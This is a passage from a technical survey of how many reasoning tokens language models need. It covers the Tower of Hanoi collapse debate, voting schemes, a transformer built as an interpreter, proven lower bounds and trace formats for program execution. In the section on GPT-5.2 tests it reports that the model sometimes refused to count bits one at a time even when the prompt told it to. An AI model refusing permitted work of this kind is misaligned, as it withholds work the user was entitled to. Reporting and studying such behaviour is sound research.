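Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test confused reasoning with the length of the output. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) At ten tokens per move, twice the figure used earlier for this puzzle, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, so a 64,000-token limit rules out solutions for more than 12 disks. Someone who repeated the experiment had also seen a model stop partway through, writing that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.

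The output limit can't explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi at eight or nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before reaching the limit, and argues that they stopped too early because they wrongly estimated how much they could write. In a small preliminary test, several models wrote a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the method, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves.

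In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models made wrong moves long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, only about 400 tokens into the list. The errors also don't fit a constant error rate per move, because then the number of disks would not affect when the first error came. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

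In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks onwards, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. The researchers ran ten trials per size, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but output limits evidently explain only part of the collapse.

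The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues used a river-crossing puzzle too, and Lawsen pointed out that its larger versions had no solution. On solvable versions, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs of people across with a boat for four, in up to 200 moves. It had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with few solutions.

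Newer models have continued to fail on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, at several levels of difficulty in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). All six solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. The researchers recorded a "collapse" when a model gave no complete, readable solution within its token budget, and they didn't raise the budget for harder levels. Some of the collapses may therefore be of the kind Lawsen had in mind.

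### Buying reliability with extra tokens

If the models can make single moves reliably, software can prompt them for one move at a time and check each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi this way, in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position.

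The software called the model repeatedly for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), then the correct answer wins by a margin of k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues found that the model made an error on about one move in a thousand. At that accuracy (p = 0.999), voting with k = 3 selects a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect million-move solution is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

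This takes at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the compute for a task with s steps grows as s log s. Because each call starts with a short prompt, the model never has to attend to a million-step history.

Voting works only if repeated attempts go wrong in different places. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this condition fails on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps n red and n blue checkers along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini got nearly every step right, but from n = 12 it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Typically, it lost one checker when copying a long row of identical ones.

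For n = 13, the solution has 195 moves. If the model always got 194 of them right and had a 50% chance on the other, its average error rate would be only 0.26% per move. Voting would remove almost all errors if they were spread evenly at that rate. But when they all fall on one hard move, voting still gets that move right only half the time, and if the model is usually wrong there, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

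Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the one before it. A prediction that starts a move earlier approaches the hard step differently and often gets it right. This method raised o4-mini's success rate for n = 12 from 16% with plain voting to 56%, but it also increased the tokens per solution from 1.3 million to 5.6 million, or about 33,000 for each of the 168 moves.

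### When longer reasoning stops helping

Extra tokens don't always improve accuracy. Splitting every step of a computation in two doubles the number of places where an error can occur, so it helps only if it cuts the error rate per step by more than half. If errors are independent, the best length is the one at which further splitting no longer reduces the error rate by that much. That length depends on the model and the task. The switch from lines to bytecode instructions in Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' experiment is close to this limit, since it improved accuracy on nested loops but hardly changed it on CruxEval.

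In free-form reasoning, a model can also keep generating tokens after it has found the answer. Shojaee and colleagues checked each candidate solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on Tower of Hanoi puzzles. With one to four disks, correct solutions often came early, and the share of correct candidates tended to fall as the reasoning continued. With five to seven disks, later candidates were somewhat better than early ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct at any point. On the easiest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well or better with fewer tokens.

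Meyerson and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's error rate within single calls rose sharply with response length, from about one in a thousand for short responses to about one in ten for those over roughly 700 tokens. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model may write more because its reasoning about a move has already gone wrong. The cause hardly mattered for their purposes, because they discarded any response over 750 tokens and queried the model again.

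Utsho and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning on hard puzzles didn't reliably produce more correct solutions, and some of it became repetitive. They compared outputs that differed in length for many reasons, so their results don't give an optimal length either. To find one, an experimenter would have to vary the token budget while keeping the model and problem fixed.

### A computer compiled into a transformer

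Models normally need more compute for attention as the text grows, and they risk making errors as they write. In March 2026, the company Percepta presented a transformer that avoids much of both problems. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes how the team built an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, directly into the weights. It runs WebAssembly, a simple instruction language into which compilers can translate C programs. The transformer receives a program as tokens and writes out its execution for millions of steps without calling outside software. A summary on the news aggregator daily.dev gives its speed as more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor.

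The trace is still as long as the execution. What changes is the cost of looking something up in it. Percepta's attention heads use keys and queries of only two numbers each, which is enough to find a memory address exactly. For example, the model can store address j with the key (2j, −j²) and look for address i with the query (i, 1). The match between them is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. A query for address 3 scores 8 against address 2, 9 against address 3 and 8 against address 4.

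Two-number keys are points on a plane, and the best match for a query is the point that lies farthest in the query's direction. That point is always on the outline of the set, called its convex hull. The corners of the outline have a fixed order, so software can find the best match by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. In a trace of a million tokens, this takes about 20 comparisons per lookup. Over the full trace, each head makes around 20 million comparisons, compared with 500 billion for ordinary attention. The pass through the weights still takes the same amount of compute for every token.

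A developer has tested the idea independently. The blog post *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, by @austegard.com, describes the test, and the code is in oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*. This version also uses an attention lookup to fetch every instruction and every value from memory. The post and the code have the same author, so they count as one reproduction.

Percepta's system proves that a transformer can run long programs reliably if it has the right weights. But people worked out those weights, so the result doesn't show that training would find them, or that existing language models contain anything similar. The fast lookup doesn't work in those models either. It needs heads that pick a single best match, whereas ordinary attention blends many positions. It also needs keys with two numbers, and those in Llama 3 70B have 128. In that many dimensions, the corners of the outline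 no longer form a simple sequence that software can search by repeatedly halving it.

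## The fewest tokens a problem requires

The token complexity of a problem is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that lets a given kind of model solve any input of size n. Unlike the length of a particular trace, it doesn't depend on the method or the format.

### One token per gate or machine step

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute simple functions of bits, such as AND, OR and NOT. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, one per gate.

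The gates are listed so that each comes after the gates that feed it. Each position encoding, the vector that marks a position in the text, gives the type of the next gate and the index numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two bits, which are either in the input or already written. The feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the resulting bit as its next token. A deeper circuit doesn't require more layers in the model, because every written bit goes back in at the bottom layer.

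The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list has an odd number of ones. For two bits a and b, it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which takes four gates. Computing the parity of n bits by adding one bit at a time takes 4(n − 1) gates. At one token per gate, that is 28 tokens for eight bits and 3,996 for a thousand.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so this construction needs a different model for each length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes a single model that works for every length, provided the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. It simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and rewrites symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time and following fixed rules. Simulating t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each symbol of the answer.

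Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, so the model never copies out the tape. The model finds the machine's current cell by adding up all the moves so far. To find out what the cell contains, it uses attention to retrieve the token from the machine's most recent visit there, which records the symbol the machine wrote.

Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a similar result, O(t + n) tokens, for ordinary attention and low-precision numbers, although the model's vectors must get longer as t grows.

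A Turing machine can be slower than an ordinary computer because it must move through memory one cell at a time, while a computer can go directly to any address. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal note that searching a network for a path takes O(n) steps with direct access to memory and O(n²) without it. The number of tokens their simulation uses is therefore an upper bound on the number required, and some problems may need far fewer.

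### Too few tokens to help

A model that writes only O(log n) tokens before its answer can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, which is also the limit for a model that writes none. In Li and colleagues' argument, the model writes T tokens, each 0 or 1, before its answer, so there are 2^T possible chains. A circuit can try all the chains at once, check whether the model would have written each one, and output the answer from the one that passes.

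Simulating a chain of T tokens this way takes about 2^T copies of the circuit for a single forward pass. The copies run side by side, so the depth hardly increases. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a chain of 10 tokens needs 1,024 copies, and a chain of 20 needs about a million, or n². In general, a chain of c · log₂ n tokens needs n^c copies, which is still polynomial in n. A chain of 1,000 tokens would need 2^1000 copies, or 2^n, which is no longer polynomial, so the argument doesn't work for chains that long.

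For longer chains, running time gives another lower bound. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an ordinary algorithm can imitate, in roughly (n + t)² steps, a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t. If every algorithm for some problem needs n³ steps, a chain of thought for it must have at least on the order of n^1.5 tokens. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that hardly anyone has proved that a particular practical problem needs more than linear time, so this approach gives few useful bounds.

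A proof can show that some problems need long chains without identifying those problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that when chains are at least as long as the input, even a slight increase in the exponent of the chain length lets transformers solve more problems. For example, on inputs of length n, transformers can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens that they cannot solve with any fixed multiple of n tokens.

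The proof is by contradiction. Suppose n tokens were as good as n^1.5. Take a problem that needs m² tokens for inputs of length m, and pad each input with filler symbols to a length N of about m^(4/3). Then m² is about N^1.5, so the assumption implies that about N tokens are enough for the padded problem. A model given the original input can write the filler itself, and for long inputs the filler and the solution together take fewer than m^1.5 tokens. So n^1.5 tokens would be as good as n². Repeating the argument extends this to n³, n⁵ and n⁹. But Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations, combined with a classical theorem about running times, imply that n⁹ tokens can solve problems that n tokens can't. Le and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for chains shorter than the input.

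### A limit on information flow

Tomlinson and colleagues obtained lower bounds on the number of tokens specific problems require by assuming a limit on how much information a transformer can move around during one forward pass. They used the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a simplified model of a forward pass that they had introduced in 2025.

Cut the text at any point into a prefix and a suffix. Information can cross the cut in two ways:

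- The model can pass on a summary of the prefix that is a bits long. The summary can't depend on the suffix, which comes later in the text.
- Attention can fetch b individual tokens from the prefix, and the choice of tokens can depend on the suffix.

The model then computes its next token from the summary, the fetched tokens and the whole suffix. This token must be correct wherever the cut falls. The computations on either side of the cut can be arbitrarily difficult. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

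Parity is BAPO-easy because one bit can hold the parity of any prefix. Looking up the item at a given position is also BAPO-easy because it takes one fetched token. Majority, or deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros, is BAPO-hard. The natural way to summarize a prefix is to count its ones, but for a list of n items that count takes about log₂ n bits, which exceeds any fixed limit once the list is long enough.

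With a chain of thought, the model performs one such step for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the text for the next step. Tomlinson and colleagues showed that, with enough written steps, a fixed a and b are sufficient for any problem that a computer can solve. They then asked how many steps that takes.

### Why majority needs linearly many tokens

Suppose a model with a one-bit summary and one fetched token could always decide majority. Take three prefixes that are identical except in three places, where they contain 111, 011 and 001. The shared part has equal numbers of zeros and ones, so it doesn't affect the majority.

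1. One bit allows only two different summaries, so at least two of the three prefixes have the same one. Say they are the prefixes with 111 and 011.
2. Attention fetches one token. Whoever constructs the prefixes can work out which positions attract the most attention and put shared bits there. The fetched token is then the same for both prefixes.
3. Now add the suffix 001 to both. Outside the shared part, one list has four ones and two zeros, which is a majority. The other has three of each, which isn't.

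The model receives identical information about the two lists, so it gives the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong. The suffix 001 also separates 111 from 001, and the suffix 011 separates the remaining pair. A longer summary doesn't prevent the error, because the same construction works with 2^a + 1 prefixes, one more than the number of possible summaries.

A short chain of thought doesn't change this. The model gets identical information from both lists, so it writes the same first token for each. The text after the cut is then still identical, so it writes the same second token, and so on to the same answer. However, each new token may direct attention to another position in the prefix, and both lists must have the same bit there too. Every reasoning token therefore uses up a certain number of shared positions. A list of n bits runs out of these positions only if the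 chain's length is at least some fixed fraction of n, so majority needs Ω(n) tokens. In this construction the fraction is about 1/(2^(2a+2) · b). With a one-bit summary and one fetched token, that is one reasoning token for every 16 bits of input.

### Four problems and their bounds

For majority, a model can write the number of ones so far after each bit of the list. If its vocabulary has a separate token for every possible count, this takes n tokens for a list of n bits. If it must write the counts in binary, each count takes about log₂ n tokens, so a list of a thousand bits takes about 10,000 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that nothing shorter is possible with a binary vocabulary.

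In triplet matching, the model must decide whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of some fixed number. With the list 3, 8, 5, 2 and multiples of 10, the answer is yes, because 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. For each number, the model writes the partner that number would need, then whether the list contains that partner. This takes about two tokens per number, and Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of tokens must grow at least linearly with the length of the list.

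Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another in a network with n nodes and m one-way links. The best method the researchers found searches the network and writes out the status of all n nodes each time it visits a node, which takes O(n²) tokens. The lower bound is Ω(m) tokens. The two bounds match if most pairs of nodes are linked, but for 101 nodes and 303 links, n² is 10,201, over thirty times m. It is not known whether O(m + n) tokens would be enough.

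Pointer chasing needs far fewer tokens. Each item in a list gives the position of another item, and the task is to follow these pointers for k hops. In the list 3, 5, 2, 1, 4, three hops from position 1 lead to positions 3, 2 and then 5. The model writes one token per hop, however long the list is. If the number of hops is the square root of the list's length, a list of a million items takes a thousand tokens. The problem is still BAPO-hard, so a BAPO-hard problem doesn't always need as many tokens as its input has.

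| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | Ω(n) | O(n log n) |
| Triplet matching, n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n) |
| Reachability, n nodes and m links | Ω(m) | O(n²) |
| Pointer chasing, k hops | more than one token | O(k) |

Pointer chasing is BAPO-hard even with log n hops. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result that O(log n) tokens add nothing, because their argument assumes a vocabulary of fixed size. In pointer chasing, each token can stand for any of n positions, so ten hops through a list of a thousand allow 10^30 possible chains. The number of chains grows faster than any polynomial, so a circuit of polynomial size can't try them all.

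The upper bounds in the table need one extra restriction. The original BAPO model allows arbitrarily powerful computation on either side of the cut. If the model copies out the whole input, one side of any cut contains a complete copy and can solve the problem at once. Every yes-or-no problem could then be solved in n + 1 tokens, including problems that no computer can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore required that a BAPO with the same limits be able to compute the summary. The lower bounds hold with or without this restriction.

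### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested two models from 2025 on majority, triplet matching and reachability. They used six input sizes from 5 to 101, with 250 yes instances and 250 no instances at each size. The majority lists were as evenly split as possible, with 51 bits of one kind and 50 of the other at the largest size.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon dropped to chance as the inputs grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better with its minimum budget of 128 reasoning tokens. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, or 80 to 90 per item, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

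On two BAPO-easy problems, finding the largest number in a list and comparing two strings of bits, GPT-5.2's token use levelled off and the model still got nearly everything right. On a third, finding the last even number in a list, token use kept growing but stayed far below that for the hard problems. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that real models keep track of positions less well than the theory assumes.

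The linear growth matches the theory's prediction, but it doesn't show that fewer tokens would have failed, since a model can use more than it needs. Limiting the length tests this more directly. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to work through each problem in its answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words helped only partly, and accuracy fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words the model was nearly perfect even at size 101, so its internal reasoning had probably used more tokens than necessary. If the bounds apply, 200 words should also become too few at some larger size, but the tests stopped at 101.

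On the majority task, written steps helped much less. GPT-5.2 often gave a total without counting step by step, and that total could be wrong. It sometimes refused to count the bits one at a time even when the prompt told it to. Tomlinson and colleagues presume that OpenAI had trained or instructed it not to reveal its reasoning. So a model doesn't always use a short, reliable method when one exists.

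### Why parity is easy in one model and hard in another

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already proved linear lower bounds in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. In their model, each attention head reads only the position that best matches its query. They proved that computing the parity of n bits takes Ω(n) reasoning tokens. Writing the running parity after each bit takes n tokens, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

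Heads that read one position each don't always need many steps to take in a whole list. A single head can check whether every bit is 1 by searching for a 0 anywhere in the list. That answer also depends on every bit, and every bit influences which position the head reads.

The proof fixes some of the input bits to draw the attention heads away from the rest. Amiri and colleagues showed that after fixing a small share of the input, each hidden state depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. Fixing those bits as well determines the first reasoning token, and fixing a few more determines the next. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this process can determine every token in it, including the answer, and still leave most of the input free. For parity that is impossible, because changing any free bit changes the answer. The same reasoning applies to majority, since fixing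 a tenth of the bits can't determine which value is in the majority.

Amiri and colleagues proved similar bounds for other problems:

- Computing the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers takes Ω(n) tokens. A method based on the Fourier transform gives the whole product in O(n log n), compared with n² for long multiplication.
- Finding the median of n numbers takes Ω(n) tokens, and listing the lower half in order is enough.
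- Reachability takes on the order of m log n tokens, which is also the length of the input when each link consists of two node numbers in binary.

In the BAPO model, by contrast, parity requires no reasoning tokens. The model limits how much information crosses a cut, but not the work of computing that information, and the parity of a prefix is only one bit. With hard attention, that bit is hard to compute, because a fixed number of layers whose heads each attend to one position can't combine all the bits of a long list. Majority requires reasoning tokens in both models, because the count is too large for the fixed summary in the BAPO model and too hard for hard-attention heads to compute.

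Real transformers can do more than the hard-attention model allows. Their heads can average over many positions, and researchers have constructed transformers that compute parity without a chain of thought. But training rarely produces such a model for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to 500 bits and had them write only every k-th running parity. This worked only up to about k = 3, so the chain could shrink to about a third of its full length. Replacing the running parities with dots helped much less, even with more dots than bits. The hard-attention bound therefore describes what trained models do better than it describes what transformers can do in principle. Researchers don't yet know whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains for any of these problems.

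### What the bounds assume

The lower bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each size and don't rule out short chains for easier ones. For example, if nine tenths of the bits in a list are ones, a model can guess the majority from a small sample. Amiri and colleagues name bounds for average inputs as an open problem.

The BAPO bounds also depend on how small a and b are. Real hidden states consist of thousands of numbers, but experiments support the hypothesis that only a little of this information crosses a cut reliably. A ten-bit summary could hold the number of ones in any list of up to 1,023 bits, so majority would need no chain at the sizes in the experiments. With such a summary, the proof guarantees a need for only one reasoning token per 4.2 million bits of input. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 fails on 101 bits without reasoning. Either the model's effective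 summary is smaller than seven bits, or something else causes the errors.

If their assumptions hold, the linear bounds rule out a fixed token budget that works for inputs of every size. None of the bounds gives an exact token count, so writing two words per item instead of 90 tokens would save a great deal without contradicting any theorem.

The circuit and Turing-machine simulations prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal stress that training may not find them. The simulations also fix the number of tokens in advance for each input length, as most formal definitions do. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that this number can't be known beforehand when a model simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, so the model needs a special token to show that it has finished, much as real models do.

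None of these results covers models that use tools. A model with a Python interpreter can count the ones in a list by writing one short line of code. If the code can read the list directly, the line doesn't need to be longer for a longer list.

### A minimum length for each question

Most questions that people ask a language model have no natural input size, so a growth rate doesn't apply to them. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) use "token complexity" in another sense. They hypothesize that each question has a threshold τ for a given model, and that the model answers correctly exactly when its response has at least τ tokens, regardless of the prompt.

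They tested this on three sets of mathematics problems with models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered every question with 31 different prompts, designed to produce responses of different lengths. Some prompts limited the number of words or steps, while others asked for bullet points, bad grammar or Chinese. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when its response was longer than about 53 tokens and wrong when it was shorter, with exceptions for only two of the 31 prompts.

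For each question, Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, these thresholds classified between 90% and 97% of the answers correctly, depending on the model and the problem set. These figures probably make the hypothesis look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same 31 answers they used to test it. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also counts as a perfect fit, although it provides no evidence of a threshold.

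The threshold isn't a proven minimum either. A prompt outside the 31, or further training, might produce a correct answer in fewer tokens. Length alone can't make an answer right, since Lee and colleagues restrict the hypothesis to reasonable chains of thought and would not expect a hundred tokens of blank space to help. Tomlinson and colleagues see their lower bounds as support for the hypothesis. The bounds do support the idea that some problems require a minimum number of tokens, but they don't imply that a model will succeed once it exceeds that number.

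## Ways to write fewer steps

A model can save tokens on a long computation by generating fewer or by keeping fewer in its context. Most methods do only one of these well, and some do neither on unfavourable programs.

| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens held in context |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only changed variables | fewer, unless large variables keep changing | fewer, to the same extent |
| Keeping one current state | no fewer, sometimes more | the program and its state |
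| Predicting several steps at once | fewer, by a limited factor | no more than with single steps |
| Erasing finished work | no fewer | what the computation still needs |
| Shorter wording | fewer, by some percentage | fewer, by the same percentage |
| Running code in an interpreter | need not grow with the iterations | the code and what it prints |

The main evidence on trace formats comes from Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Edinburgh. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B separately for each of three formats, with similar settings. In the full format, the model writes each line that runs, followed by all the local variables. In the compact format, it writes only the variables that have changed. In the dynamic scratchpad format, it keeps a single description of the program's current state and replaces it at every step. Some dynamic-scratchpad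 models always predict the next line, while others can predict up to ten lines ahead.

The researchers tested these models on CruxEval and on just under 100 MBPP functions with nested loops. For longer executions, they used the halving-and-tripling (Collatz) function, the four-bit binary counter, and a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. They ran the first two on nine inputs between 4 and 3,038, and the Fibonacci program on the five smallest of these, up to 103.

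| Format | CruxEval | Nested loops | Collatz | Counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full history | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Changed variables only | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Current state, one line at a time | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Current state, up to ten lines at a time | 60.8% | 43% | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

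With so few nested-loop functions and long executions, only the large gaps in this table mean much.

### Writing only the variables that change

The while loop traced earlier has two variables, x and k. Over N iterations, a full trace lists 6N + 7 values and a compact trace lists 2N + 2, or 6,007 and 2,002 for a thousand iterations. But the compact trace still has 3N + 4 lines of code, so its length also grows linearly with N.

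The saving can be much larger if a program has many variables. In straight-line code where each of 50 lines creates a new variable, a full trace contains 1,275 values and a compact one only 50, because the number of values in the compact trace grows linearly with the length of the program instead of quadratically. But when bubble sort runs on a list in reverse order, every comparison leads to a swap, so the compact trace copies out the list as often as the full one.

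The number of tokens also depends on how a format marks unchanged variables. CWM writes an ellipsis for each one, so every variable still takes tokens. Beck and colleagues use a single marker for all the unchanged variables, and print the complete list only when execution enters or leaves a function or jumps to another line.

In Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' tests, the compact format was always at least as accurate as the full one. It was clearly more accurate on nested loops, and on each of the three long programs it solved one more input, n = 103. The Collatz function takes 353 steps on that input, so a limit of 8,192 tokens allows only about 23 per step, and the full traces may have exceeded the limit. The compact format failed on every larger input.

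### Replacing the history with the current state

A dynamic scratchpad avoids this limit because the model needs only the program and the latest state to work out the next one. Suppose the program takes 100 tokens and each state takes 30:

| Steps | Tokens generated | Longest text with full history | Longest text with current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 30,130 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 300,130 | 160 |
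| 14,055 | 421,650 | 421,780 | 160 |

The context never exceeds 160 tokens (the program, the old state and the new state), but the model generates 30 new tokens at every step. If it also has to reread the program and the old state each time, it reads 1.8 million input tokens over 14,055 steps, although software can cache the program.

For some tasks this method even increases the output. In Meyerson and colleagues' million-move Tower of Hanoi solution, every answer had to include the new position of the disks, while a model that writes the whole solution in one response only has to list the moves.

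The state must also contain everything that matters for the next step. If a loop goes through the letters a, b, a, the current letter alone doesn't show whether the loop is at the beginning or the end. With a full history, the model can look back and check. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore added a count of completed iterations to the state. Text operations remained a problem, because the model had to count characters from the beginning at every step instead of continuing from the previous one. The researchers think this explains most of the gap of about five points between the dynamic and full scratchpads on CruxEval.

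On long executions, the dynamic scratchpad did far better than the other formats. For n = 3,038, the binary counter takes 14,055 steps, and the model predicted every step correctly. To have a 50% chance of this, a model can average no more than about one mistake per 20,000 steps. The same model got 3.7% of individual states wrong on CruxEval. The counter is probably much easier, since it repeats a few simple operations on four true-or-false values and involves no text. Still, the model failed on n = 2,620 for both the counter and the Collatz function.

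The counter also has a shortcut. It returns to its starting position every 16 counts, so its final value depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 16, which is 14 for n = 3,038. A model that recognised this could give the answer after one short division, but direct prediction was correct for only one of the nine inputs.

### Predicting several steps at once

To shorten the output itself, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a model to predict a program's state from one to ten lines ahead. At each point the model makes all ten predictions, and the software keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. That prediction is often for a line beyond the next one, so the execution can advance several lines at a time.

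This worked well for the Collatz function. The model solved eight of nine inputs, as many as the one-line model, with 39% of the steps. The two models failed on different inputs, but the figure is also 39% for the seven that both solved. For Fibonacci numbers, the model needed about 42% of the steps.

On the binary counter, it solved only the smallest of the nine inputs, because its confidence did not reliably indicate which prediction was right. It also did worse than direct prediction on nested loops. The step counts leave out some of the work, because the software needs up to ten candidate predictions to choose from at each point.

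The researchers also calculated how well the model could have done with perfect choices. They used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the shortest chain of correct predictions from input to output. With this search, the model solved all nine inputs for both the Collatz function and the counter, and the 14,055-step execution shrank to 1,520 steps. These results are upper bounds on what a better way of choosing among the same predictions could achieve, because the search has to know the true state at every point, which requires having already run the program. For the counter, the model did make enough correct predictions, but the software failed to pick them out.

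A user can choose how far to jump, so the model doesn't have to. Beck and colleagues fine-tuned CWM to behave like a debugger, a tool programmers use to move through a running program. The user can tell the model to go to a particular line or to the end of the function, and it predicts the state there directly. With one jump to the return line, it got 83.2% of CruxEval outputs right, while the original CWM scored 58.1% when it had to predict the return value in one step. The 83.2% is close to the 87.7% CWM achieved with full traces, but CruxEval functions run for only about eleven lines. Accuracy fell as jumps skipped a larger share of a function, and it fell faster for a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters.

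Transformers may need the state written out often. Rahmani tested CWM on programs that repeatedly reorder the values of five variables. When the model was given the correct line of code at each step, it still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 reorderings. Rahmani attributes this to the trace including the full state after every line, and cites concurrent work in which transformers lost track of the state sooner than linear recurrent networks when the trace included it less often.

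### What a saving of 61% buys

Writing 39% of the steps is a considerable saving, but ten times as many iterations still take ten times as many tokens. The growth rate stays the same, and the faster a trace grows, the less the saving helps. If a model can write 128,000 tokens and each format shrinks to 39% of its length, the largest inputs it can handle are:

| Trace | Full length | 39% of the length |
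|---|---|---|
| While loop, 23 tokens per line | 1,853 iterations | 4,755 iterations |
| Bubble sort, one token per item | 63 items | 87 items |
| Trying all combinations of n yes-or-no values, one token each | n = 16 | n = 18 |

A model that can jump at most ten lines at a time must write at least a tenth of the states, even if it chooses its jumps perfectly, so the number of written steps still grows in proportion to the length of the computation. In the idealised search on the counter, the number of steps rose from 564 to 1,520 as n rose from 1,127 to 3,038, both by a factor of 2.7.

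### Erasing finished work

A model that solves a problem in parts often needs only the result of each part. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to mark where a subproblem begins and where its answer begins and ends. When the model writes the last marker, software deletes the working and the markers, leaving the answer. For example, to calculate (17 + 25) × (8 + 3), the model could work out 17 + 25 digit by digit, after which the context would contain only 42 × (8 + 3). Subproblems can contain further subproblems, much as functions in a program can call other functions.

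The method saves most when a search has many branches. One task was to evaluate logical formulas in which some variables need only one suitable value and others have to work for both true and false. The standard approach tries both values of each variable, so the number of branches can double with every additional variable. For ten variables, erasing the working cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649, because the text only has to contain the current branch.

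The total number of generated tokens was the same in both cases, but erasure reduced the compute for attention because each new token had far fewer earlier tokens to attend to. However, the software has to recompute the KV cache for every answer it keeps, because the text before the answer has changed.

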